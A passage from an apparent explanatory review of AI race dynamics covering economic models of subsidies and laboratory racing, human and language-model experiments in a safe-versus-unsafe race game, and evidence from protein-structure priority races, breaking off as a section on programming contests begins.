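A subsidy for only one firm works differently. If it is large enough, the other firms can't compete, so the favoured firm can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. The chance of a disaster then falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes that the firm wants only to win. If its owners value a more capable system for its own sake, they may keep pushing performance after their rivals have fallen behind.

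When one firm gets more performance than its rival from the same computing power, which one is safer to subsidize depends partly on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, it is usually safer to subsidize the stronger firm, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it. If any firm can, a bigger lead may do more harm than good by making the weaker firm cut corners. It is then better to subsidize the weaker firm when *θ* is low and the stronger one when *θ* is high. In Jensen and colleagues' example, giving no subsidy is safest when *θ* is very high.

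Supporting the more careful firm is not always right either. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is hard to achieve while the other thinks it is easy. A subsidy should go to the firm that thinks safety is hard if the two disagree strongly, but it may be safer to subsidize the other if they disagree only a little. If one firm is more careful because it has more to lose from a disaster, subsidizing the less careful firm is often better. The careful firm won't give up much safety even when it is behind, whereas the less careful one becomes safer once it has a comfortable lead.

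Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically. The subsidies also have no conditions, so a firm can spend the savings however it likes. The paper leaves for later research the idea of offering cheaper computing power to firms that commit to a certain level of safety.

### How long a racing laboratory will wait

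Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much racing speeds up laboratories. The paper is an unrefereed working paper from November 2026, and its inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Most of the important inputs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race through a dangerous period of development. At full speed this period takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

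The period runs from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The danger is greater when models are more capable and when they improve faster. What safety researchers learn each month makes every later stage less dangerous.

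A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If no catastrophe occurs, each is worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize, Π.

Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount of hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A *V* of 1 percent means that an extra month lowers the total hazard over the whole period by 0.01. Suppose one of *N* equal laboratories considers arriving a month sooner.

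If every laboratory sped up by a month, the total hazard would rise by *V*. Each of the *N* laboratories is responsible for an equal share of the hazard, so if only one sped up by a month, the total would rise by *V*/*N*.

**The gain from earlier income.** Money that arrives a month sooner is worth more, by the monthly discount rate, *r*.

**The gain from a head start.** Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, so *κ* measures how much a lead helps. A laboratory that is level with its rivals has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a small head start raises this chance by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² per month. Multiplying this increase by the prize, Π, and dividing by the laboratory's expected payoff without a head start, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a proportional gain of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* per month, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

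In equilibrium the cost equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition,

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much hazard. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, no laboratory gains a head start and the industry takes all of the hazard into account, so the condition is *V* = *r*.

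In the main scenario, *r* is 0.25 percent a month and the prize is worth three times *B*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three laboratories, *π* is one-half, so the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × ½, or about 8.3 percent a month.

| | *Nr* | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
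|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and 75 percent in the row for three laboratories are inputs, and Gan chose *κ* so that the model would reproduce them. The other rows are results. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. (One laboratory that slowed down this much alone would achieve only about a quarter of the reduction.)

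A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete pause. The share has to be this low because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a laboratory that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end by only about four months. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47 percent.

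The case for delay depends on safety researchers learning at a steady rate, regardless of how capable the models are. If they learned nothing over time, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. People who think safety research needs more powerful models will therefore expect less benefit from waiting.

### More laboratories and a larger reward

In the table, each laboratory races harder as more join, partly because of how the model divides the risk. Gan assumes that each of two laboratories carries half of the industry's hazard, and each of four carries a quarter. In the model, adding a laboratory therefore makes the others less dangerous and gives each of them less reason to hold back. In reality, one company's AI systems don't become safer because another company starts building its own.

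If each laboratory's own hazard stays the same instead, the hurdles for two, three and four laboratories are 7.5, 8.3 and 8.0 percent. The fourth laboratory then makes the others slightly less hurried, because the prize is a smaller part of what they stand to gain. But each added laboratory is another source of danger, and total risk still rises with each one in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five laboratories. The finding that more laboratories mean more danger is therefore more reliable than the finding that they make each laboratory go faster.

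New laboratories in this model bring their own computing power, so its results apply when an investor pays for a new laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of computing power among more firms. Their results apply when a regulator breaks up an existing laboratory.

The size of the reward makes a large difference to both research and risk. With three laboratories, lowering the prize's share of total value from one-half to one-quarter cuts the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. If the prize's share rises to three-quarters, laboratories spend everything they can on research, and the risk is 81 percent. Halving *κ* has about the same effect as halving the prize's share. One reason *κ* might be low is that customers can easily switch when a better model comes out, so the first laboratory to arrive doesn't keep them.

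### Why the laboratories race

A racing laboratory moves faster than it would under the common rule because it competes for the prize and ignores the part of its hazard that falls on others (the hazard externality). With three laboratories at 75 percent risk, the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. How much of this reduction we attribute to ending the contest depends on whether we remove the contest or the externality first.

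If we remove the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. Making laboratories count all of their hazard accounts for the other 9 percent. If we instead make laboratories count all of their hazard first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent.

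The order matters because the two causes, competition for the reward and laboratories' neglect of part of the hazard they create, reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard from its speed will take a given risk for a third of the reward, so competition affects it much more strongly. Solving either problem alone would therefore slow the race a great deal.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent, ending the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if it comes first and 20 percent if it comes second, an average of 44 percent. If that risk is below about 12 percent, laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest, and the model can no longer reproduce the race it started from. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to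 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than the risk in general.

The contest's importance also comes partly from how the model is set up. Gan assumes that laboratories put half of their computing power into research, finds that earlier income and the hazard externality can't fully explain this, and attributes the rest to the contest. In a real company, the rest might have other causes, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small.

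### Requiring more safety work

A regulator could require every laboratory to do more safety research without limiting the pace of development. In the model, this lowers the risk, but laboratories respond by racing faster. If the required safety share rises from 5 to 10 percent of computing power, the share they put into capabilities research rises from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If the requirement is 25 percent, laboratories put the remaining 75 percent into capabilities research, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk is 53.6 percent. Combining the 25 percent requirement with a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

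Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety researchers learned 25 percent more each month, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace. But each extra month of delay would then be worth less to a racing laboratory, so it would speed up, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. For the same reason, the model predicts no slowdown from agreements that cover only safety work, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

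Laboratories in the model can't choose their own safety share, and this restriction has a large effect. Their payoff doesn't include income from customers during the race, so if they could choose, they would move computing power from serving customers to safety. Real laboratories need that income to pay for their next models. The model therefore shows how laboratories might respond to a safety requirement, but not how much safety work they would do without one.

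### Publishing everything at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published all its capability research immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge and advance together, so none could get a head start and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. Each laboratory's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so it would be worth doing only if it were worthwhile for the industry as a whole. The condition is *V* = *r*, the same as under a common rule, and laboratories would again spend an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power on research, compared with 0.33 percent if only the contest ended.

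Economists usually see this effect as a drawback of weak patents. Gilbert explains that when inventors can't keep others from using an invention, each firm expects a smaller share of the benefit, and competition can then reduce spending on research. Here the same loss of incentive makes development safer.

The result applies to complete and immediate publication. A laboratory that publishes after a delay, as real laboratories do, keeps a head start until then, and any research it never publishes gives it a reason to race again. The model also defines catastrophe as developers losing control, which leaves out the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

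The model has no foreign rivals either. Publication ends the race only among laboratories that publish. If American laboratories published everything and a Chinese laboratory published nothing, the Chinese laboratory could add the American findings to its own and take the lead.

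## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

The economic models assume that companies work out the best balance between speed and safety. In 2026, researchers published two experiments on behavior in a simple race game, one with people and one with language models. People took about as many risks when the danger was severe as when it was moderate, and they were more likely to take a risk after their rival had just taken one. But neither experiment isolated the effect of competition, so we can't conclude that racing itself made the players less safe.

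### The model behind the game

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which The Anh Han and colleagues modelled teams racing to dominate a market for AI. Unsafe teams are *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk losing everything in a setback. A team that is always unsafe has a setback with probability *p*, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

Teams in this model copy whichever strategy is earning more rather than calculating the best one, so unsafe development can spread even if it leaves every team worse off.

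Suppose the final prize matters much more than income along the way. Two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also get half each, and get it *s* times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Per unit of time, the safe pair does better if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. Suppose half of a team's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Safety therefore earns more only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

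*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all the teams would be better off if they all developed safely. Adding teams widens this range because an unsafe team is more likely to win. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent.

Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues see no need for regulation, because the teams earn more by taking risks. This counts only the teams' earnings, not harm to anyone else. They also find that the opposite problem can arise when the prize is very far off, because teams then depend on regular income and may stay safe even though they would all earn more by taking a small risk.

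Every team in this model competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gave each team its own set of rivals. When every team had four neighbours on a grid, the results barely changed. Unsafe development became less common when a few teams, called hubs, had far more rivals than the rest. If the prize was near, hubs tended to be safe, and making the best-connected teams always play safe made many of the others safer too. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few developers. But the benefit almost disappeared when they divided each team's earnings by its number of rivals. It seems to depend on hubs earning more because they compete in more races, which makes other teams copy them.

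### How people played the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, position and accumulated risk.

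A player who made an unsafe choice moved forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and it was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk but got no share of the prize.

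A single unsafe choice could greatly increase a player's expected payoff. Suppose a player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe. The player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of 6.7 percent if the maximum risk is 60 percent. The expected payoff is about 103 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe. So it is not an equilibrium for both players to always choose Safe at any of the three risk levels.

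People followed neither of the evolutionary model's two predictions. The model predicts that players will almost always be unsafe at the two lower risk levels. At the highest level, it predicts that they will start safe and then copy their rival, so that both stay safe.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by people after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
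| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

These predictions assume that players strongly favour whatever earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that people choose much more randomly.

### The hypotheses that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

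The first failure is surprising because the difference in risk was large. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who were always unsafe could expect to earn about 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 each for two who were always safe. Some participants may have misjudged the odds, or cared more about beating their rival than about such small sums.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the model predicted. This group acted unsafely more often, and its difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant. But 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups, and the researchers ran the groups at different times. Once they accounted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences were no longer significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence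 that the level of risk affected behaviour.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They ran a logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of a choice, on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so.

The coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times (*e*^0.607) as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe. Someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an unsafe one. The standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.7.

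This estimate applies to people whose own last move was safe and whose position was about average. A simpler regression gives a ratio of 2.3 for everyone. But the preregistered type of regression gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. This type of regression allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout the race. That can remove a resemblance between the two players that doesn't come from copying, but it can also remove some real copying, because players who copy each other end up alike.

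The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker, even though the paper's title presents this as the main finding. In the regression, the effect of a player's position can depend on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficients imply the following changes.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −26% |
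| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

After two safe moves, people who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After an unsafe move of their own, people instead seem to have been more likely to choose Unsafe if they were ahead.

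The original claim could still be true. People who like taking risks may move faster and so often end up in front, which would make leaders look reckless and could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of players' appetite for risk, because the researchers didn't assign positions at random.

Both findings are exploratory: the researchers chose the analysis after seeing some of the results. A *p*-value below 0.05 is weaker evidence in this case, because someone who tries enough analyses will probably get one by chance. The response to the rival's last move is more credible than the effect of falling behind, because its *p*-value is much lower (0.002) and people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to copy their opponents. A new experiment designed to test this response would provide much stronger evidence.

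Even if both patterns are real, they explain only a small part of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* also uses the same data to predict each choice from both players' last moves, their positions, the maximum risk and the round. The predictions' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe choices, was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### How far the human results apply to AI companies

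Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5, so a setback cost them a few pounds at most. An AI company could make billions by winning or go bankrupt after an accident. Its managers also have months to think about decisions that participants had to make in two minutes.

The experiment also had no hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if their choices could harm others, or less careful if somebody else bore part of the loss. In the original model, making a safe rival share the loss changes very little when the prize is near, because a team that has lost the race has little left to lose. But the teams in that model care only about their own earnings, which may not be true of people.

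Most importantly, the competition never varied. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize, and nobody developed the technology alone. Unsafe paid more in every round even without the prize, so participants might have taken just as many risks without a race. Records of scientists competing to publish are better evidence on this point, because some scientists face more competition than others.

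Players could also see every unsafe choice their rival made, whereas AI laboratories often can't tell how much testing came before a rival's release. If companies copy each other as these players did, openness about safety practices could also do harm, because news of one company's shortcut could encourage others to take shortcuts. The experiment didn't test this, because it never hid a player's choices.

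### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the game. Most of the models were small and cheap, but they included Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. In every round, a program gave both copies the rules, the current positions and the previous moves, then prompted each for a choice.

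| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the first five rounds of each game into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games didn't fit any of the patterns, so a similar average doesn't mean that a model can stand in for human participants.

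Some models reacted to risk more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 percent unsafe to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every level. As with people, the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move was its rival's last move.

The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Pham and colleagues added one of six descriptions of the company executive's willingness to take risks, ranging from cautious to bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any result from some of these models by changing the description.

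It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 percent of those about the current state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The researchers also replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with P and Q and put the game into different stories. The stories changed Qwen's choices when P meant safe but had no effect when Q meant safe, although the game was the same.

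### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. Adding companies didn't steadily increase or reduce unsafe choices.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described a bold executive, the leaders chose Unsafe more often than the company in last place (63 percent against 50). Pham and colleagues suggest that companies get into the lead by choosing Unsafe, an explanation that could also apply to people.

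These races can't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a fixed income in each round, and those that play safe lose some points. If all of them play safe, each gains 1 point a round with two companies, breaks even with four and loses 0.2 points with five. The instructions also get longer with each extra company, which could affect the models' choices. To test the effect of numbers alone, researchers would need to add rivals while keeping each company's income per round the same.

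## How competition to publish affected the quality of protein structures

Scientists usually get the most credit for a discovery if they publish it first, so they have a reason to hurry. Some face much more competition than others, and Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this difference to test whether competition makes scientists less careful. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists determined their structures faster and less accurately.

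### Why structural biology suits the question

Two teams that study the same protein are looking for the same structure. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required teams to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing. In most other sciences, it's hard to tell whether two teams are racing, because they rarely ask exactly the same question, and hard to measure how well a team did its work, as opposed to how interesting its topic was.

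The archive groups similar proteins together and records when each team collected its data, when it deposited its structure and when the structure became public. A deposited structure stays secret until its release, so two teams can solve the structure of the same protein without knowing about each other.

Most teams use X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and further work on the model improve the structure but take time, so each team has to decide when its structure is good enough. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how detailed the data is, how well the model fits data that the team set aside for testing, and how many of the model's bond angles are unrealistic. The archive calculates or checks all three, so teams can't exaggerate them.

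### Why important projects might get less time

Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Each decides how long to spend on it without knowing how far along the other is. Spending longer improves the result, with diminishing returns, but also raises the chance that the other will publish first.

Let *g* be the probability that a rival is working on the protein, and suppose the rival may have started up to *D* months earlier or later. Waiting another month then lowers a scientist's chance of finishing first by *g*/(2*D*). Let *d* be the share of the winner's credit that a scientist loses by coming second. If both work at the same speed, each comes second with probability *g*/2, and so expects 1 − *gd*/2 of the winner's credit. These assumptions imply that a scientist should stop when another month would improve quality by a proportion of only

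*r* + *gd*/[2*D*(1 − *gd*/2)],

where *r* is the monthly discount rate. The second term is the pressure of the race, which disappears if there is no rival.

The protein's importance doesn't appear in this formula, because it raises the value of hurried and careful work in the same proportion. But scientists invest more in starting work on an important protein, so a rival is more likely to be working on it. This raises *g*, which makes both scientists stop sooner. A larger reward therefore lowers quality by attracting competition. Gan's model of AI laboratories leaves out this effect because it fixes the number of laboratories in advance.

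### What happened to the most promising proteins

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had determined its structure. They predicted each paper's citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers others had already written about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. They didn't use the citations each paper actually received because those also depend on the quality of the work. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in how papers ranked, so they are more useful for comparing large groups than for judging a single protein.

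The main comparison covers about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, and includes only the first structure of each protein. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

- **Competition.** About 6 percent of low-potential projects were in a race that the archive recorded, compared with about 10 percent of high-potential ones.
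- **Time.** Teams took about 1.8 years from collecting their data to depositing a low-potential structure, and two and a half months less for a high-potential one. This leaves out the time they spent growing crystals, which the archive doesn't record.
- **Quality.** High-potential structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores followed a bell curve, a drop of this size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

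Accounting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Larger proteins tend to have worse scores, and important proteins may be harder to work on. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, a comparison that addresses the possibility that careless scientists might choose more prestigious projects. In that comparison, the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

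### Teams with less reason to race

Proteins could still differ in ways other than size, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to determine and share a wide variety of structures. These groups published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less to gain from being first. If important proteins were harder for everyone to work on, these groups should have had the same drop in quality for those proteins.

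In structural genomics groups, quality was about 0.26 standard deviations lower for high-potential structures than for low-potential ones, compared with 0.65 in ordinary laboratories. The difference, about 0.4, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. For low-potential proteins, the two kinds of team produced structures of similar quality. The structural genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other laboratories spent less time on them.

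This is good evidence that competition lowered quality, but it relies on any hidden difficulty rising with potential equally in both groups. The structural genomics groups tended to work on smaller, simpler proteins and might have avoided difficult ones in ways the data don't show. Hill and Stein think 0.4 is more likely to be too low, because these groups still published some papers and so probably cared a little about being first.

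The structural genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. A team can therefore be quick without being careless. Competition seems to harm quality by making a team stop improving its structure too soon, which can't be measured by total project time.

Structures in recorded races took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality, which fits the explanation less well. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of competition, because they include only cases in which both teams nearly finished, while scientists also respond to rivals they only suspect. As another test, they compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with those of other organisms. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations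 lower. This test works only if competition is the sole reason human proteins differ in quality, which is hard to prove.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences. They described a hypothetical project and randomly varied how much competition it faced. Researchers who read that competition was strong expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because competition was assigned at random, differences in project difficulty can't explain this result, but people don't always do what they say they would.

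### What the lower quality cost

A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more precision. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a common drug-design standard for resolution, and about 45 percent miss the standard for how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein also found that fewer drugs target structures that miss these standards.

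Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again, but this cost more than it would have cost the first team to take more time. It usually required a new experiment, at a cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that earlier teams had rushed, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions about the cost of an experiment.

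These figures cover the cost of repeating experiments. They don't include the benefit of having a rough structure a few months sooner, or any harm from relying on it before someone improved it.

### What second place is worth

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures what the loser of a scientific race gets, which many models of innovation races assume is nothing. It identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already deposited its structure when a rival's became public. The losing team had finished its work independently and would probably have come first without the rival.

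In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but deposited its structure in April 2013, a week after the Irvine team. The Irvine structure became public in June and appeared in *Science*. Leiden's followed in August and appeared in a less prominent journal. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

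On average, losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than winning ones, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Losing teams were also about 20 percent less likely to publish in a leading journal. Their structures were almost exactly as good as the winners', as we would expect if both teams had hurried equally.

Most of the loss came from journals' preference for new results. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4 percent. Editors can therefore make these races less intense by accepting papers from teams that narrowly lost, as *PLoS Biology* does. Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* describes a separate model, in which Leonid Tiokhin and his colleagues found that such policies reduce the temptation to rush. Tiokhin warns, however, that they are "no panacea".

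### When scientists overestimate the reward

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they thought would happen if they lost a race just after finishing a very promising project. The table compares the answers with the archive's records, both for all projects and for those most like the one in the survey.

| | Scientists' average estimate | All projects | Similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
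| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The earlier formula shows how much these beliefs could matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is working on the same protein and may have started up to a year earlier or later. Ignoring the discount rate, a scientist who expects to lose 21 percent of the credit by coming second should keep working until another month would improve quality by only about 0.5 percent. One who expects to lose 59 percent should stop when another month would add about 1.4 percent. Mistakenly expecting the larger loss therefore makes the pressure to hurry about three times as strong, and overestimating the chance that a rival exists would increase it further.

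The scientists may have been less wrong than the table suggests. The 21 percent is an average. Teams that published within a month of the winner lost almost no citations, but those that published eight months later lost about half. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when they lost the race received 28 percent fewer citations, and those that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the records.

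Losing can also harm a scientist's career. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations for their other work, and early-career scientists received 34 percent fewer. Only 9 percent of the scientists whom Hill and Stein contacted answered the survey, and the most worried may have been more likely to reply. The scientists probably overestimated the harm from losing, but by less than the gap between 59 and 21 percent suggests.

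### How far the findings apply to AI

AI laboratories also compete to be first, and outsiders can't easily tell how carefully they work. The protein studies show that professionals with careers at stake worked less carefully when they had more reason to expect a rival, especially on the most important projects. If AI developers behave similarly, they will rush the most valuable systems most. But we can't use the drop in the quality of protein structures to estimate the probability of an AI accident.

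Measuring quality may not be enough to protect it. Hill and Stein cite earlier research which found that leading general-interest journals tended to publish worse structures than specialist journals, even though quality could be measured objectively. Publishing AI safety test results might likewise have little effect if customers and investors care more about who is first.

Several differences make it hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller in AI:

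- **The reward.** An AI company could gain billions of dollars by winning, which gives it a much stronger reason to hurry. It can also afford far more testing than a university laboratory.
- **Customers.** People who pay for an AI system will notice frequent errors and may switch to a competitor. This encourages companies to make their products reliable, but does less to prevent rare or hidden dangers.
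- **Shared risk.** A poor protein structure doesn't destroy the team that made it. An AI disaster could destroy the company responsible, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the company may still ignore the harm to everyone else.
- **Correction.** Later teams can repeat a poor experiment. AI companies can also fix many faults after release, but they can't reverse a catastrophe.

Laboratories may also overestimate what they would gain by winning, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AGI would bring lasting dominance. Laboratories in Gan's model race less for a smaller prize, so better information about the prize could make a race safer without changing the prize itself.

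Such a belief would be harder to correct in AI. Structural biologists overestimated how much losing a race would hurt them even though their field had seen many races end, and nobody has yet seen how a race to AGI ends. Researchers could measure how much revenue and how many customers companies lose when a rival releases a similar model first, which would help show what second place is worth in the current market. But a company that expects AGI to give the winner lasting control could reasonably reply that losses from past releases don't predict what it would lose by coming second to AGI.

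## Prizes, entrants and disclosure in programming contests

Organizers of online programming contests can choose how many rivals each entrant faces and how much of each other's work entrants see, and they score every entry with the same test. On TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve set problems, extra entrants lowered the average score but had no clear effect on the best one. In a separate experiment, programmers who could read each other's code did about half as much work and produced a better winning program. These contests are better evidence about pace than about safety, because no entry could hurt anyone.

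### How extra entrants change the results

In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 645 problems that TopCoder set between 2001 and 2007. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The points available for a problem began to fall as soon as a programmer opened it, but a solution earned points only if it passed automatic tests.

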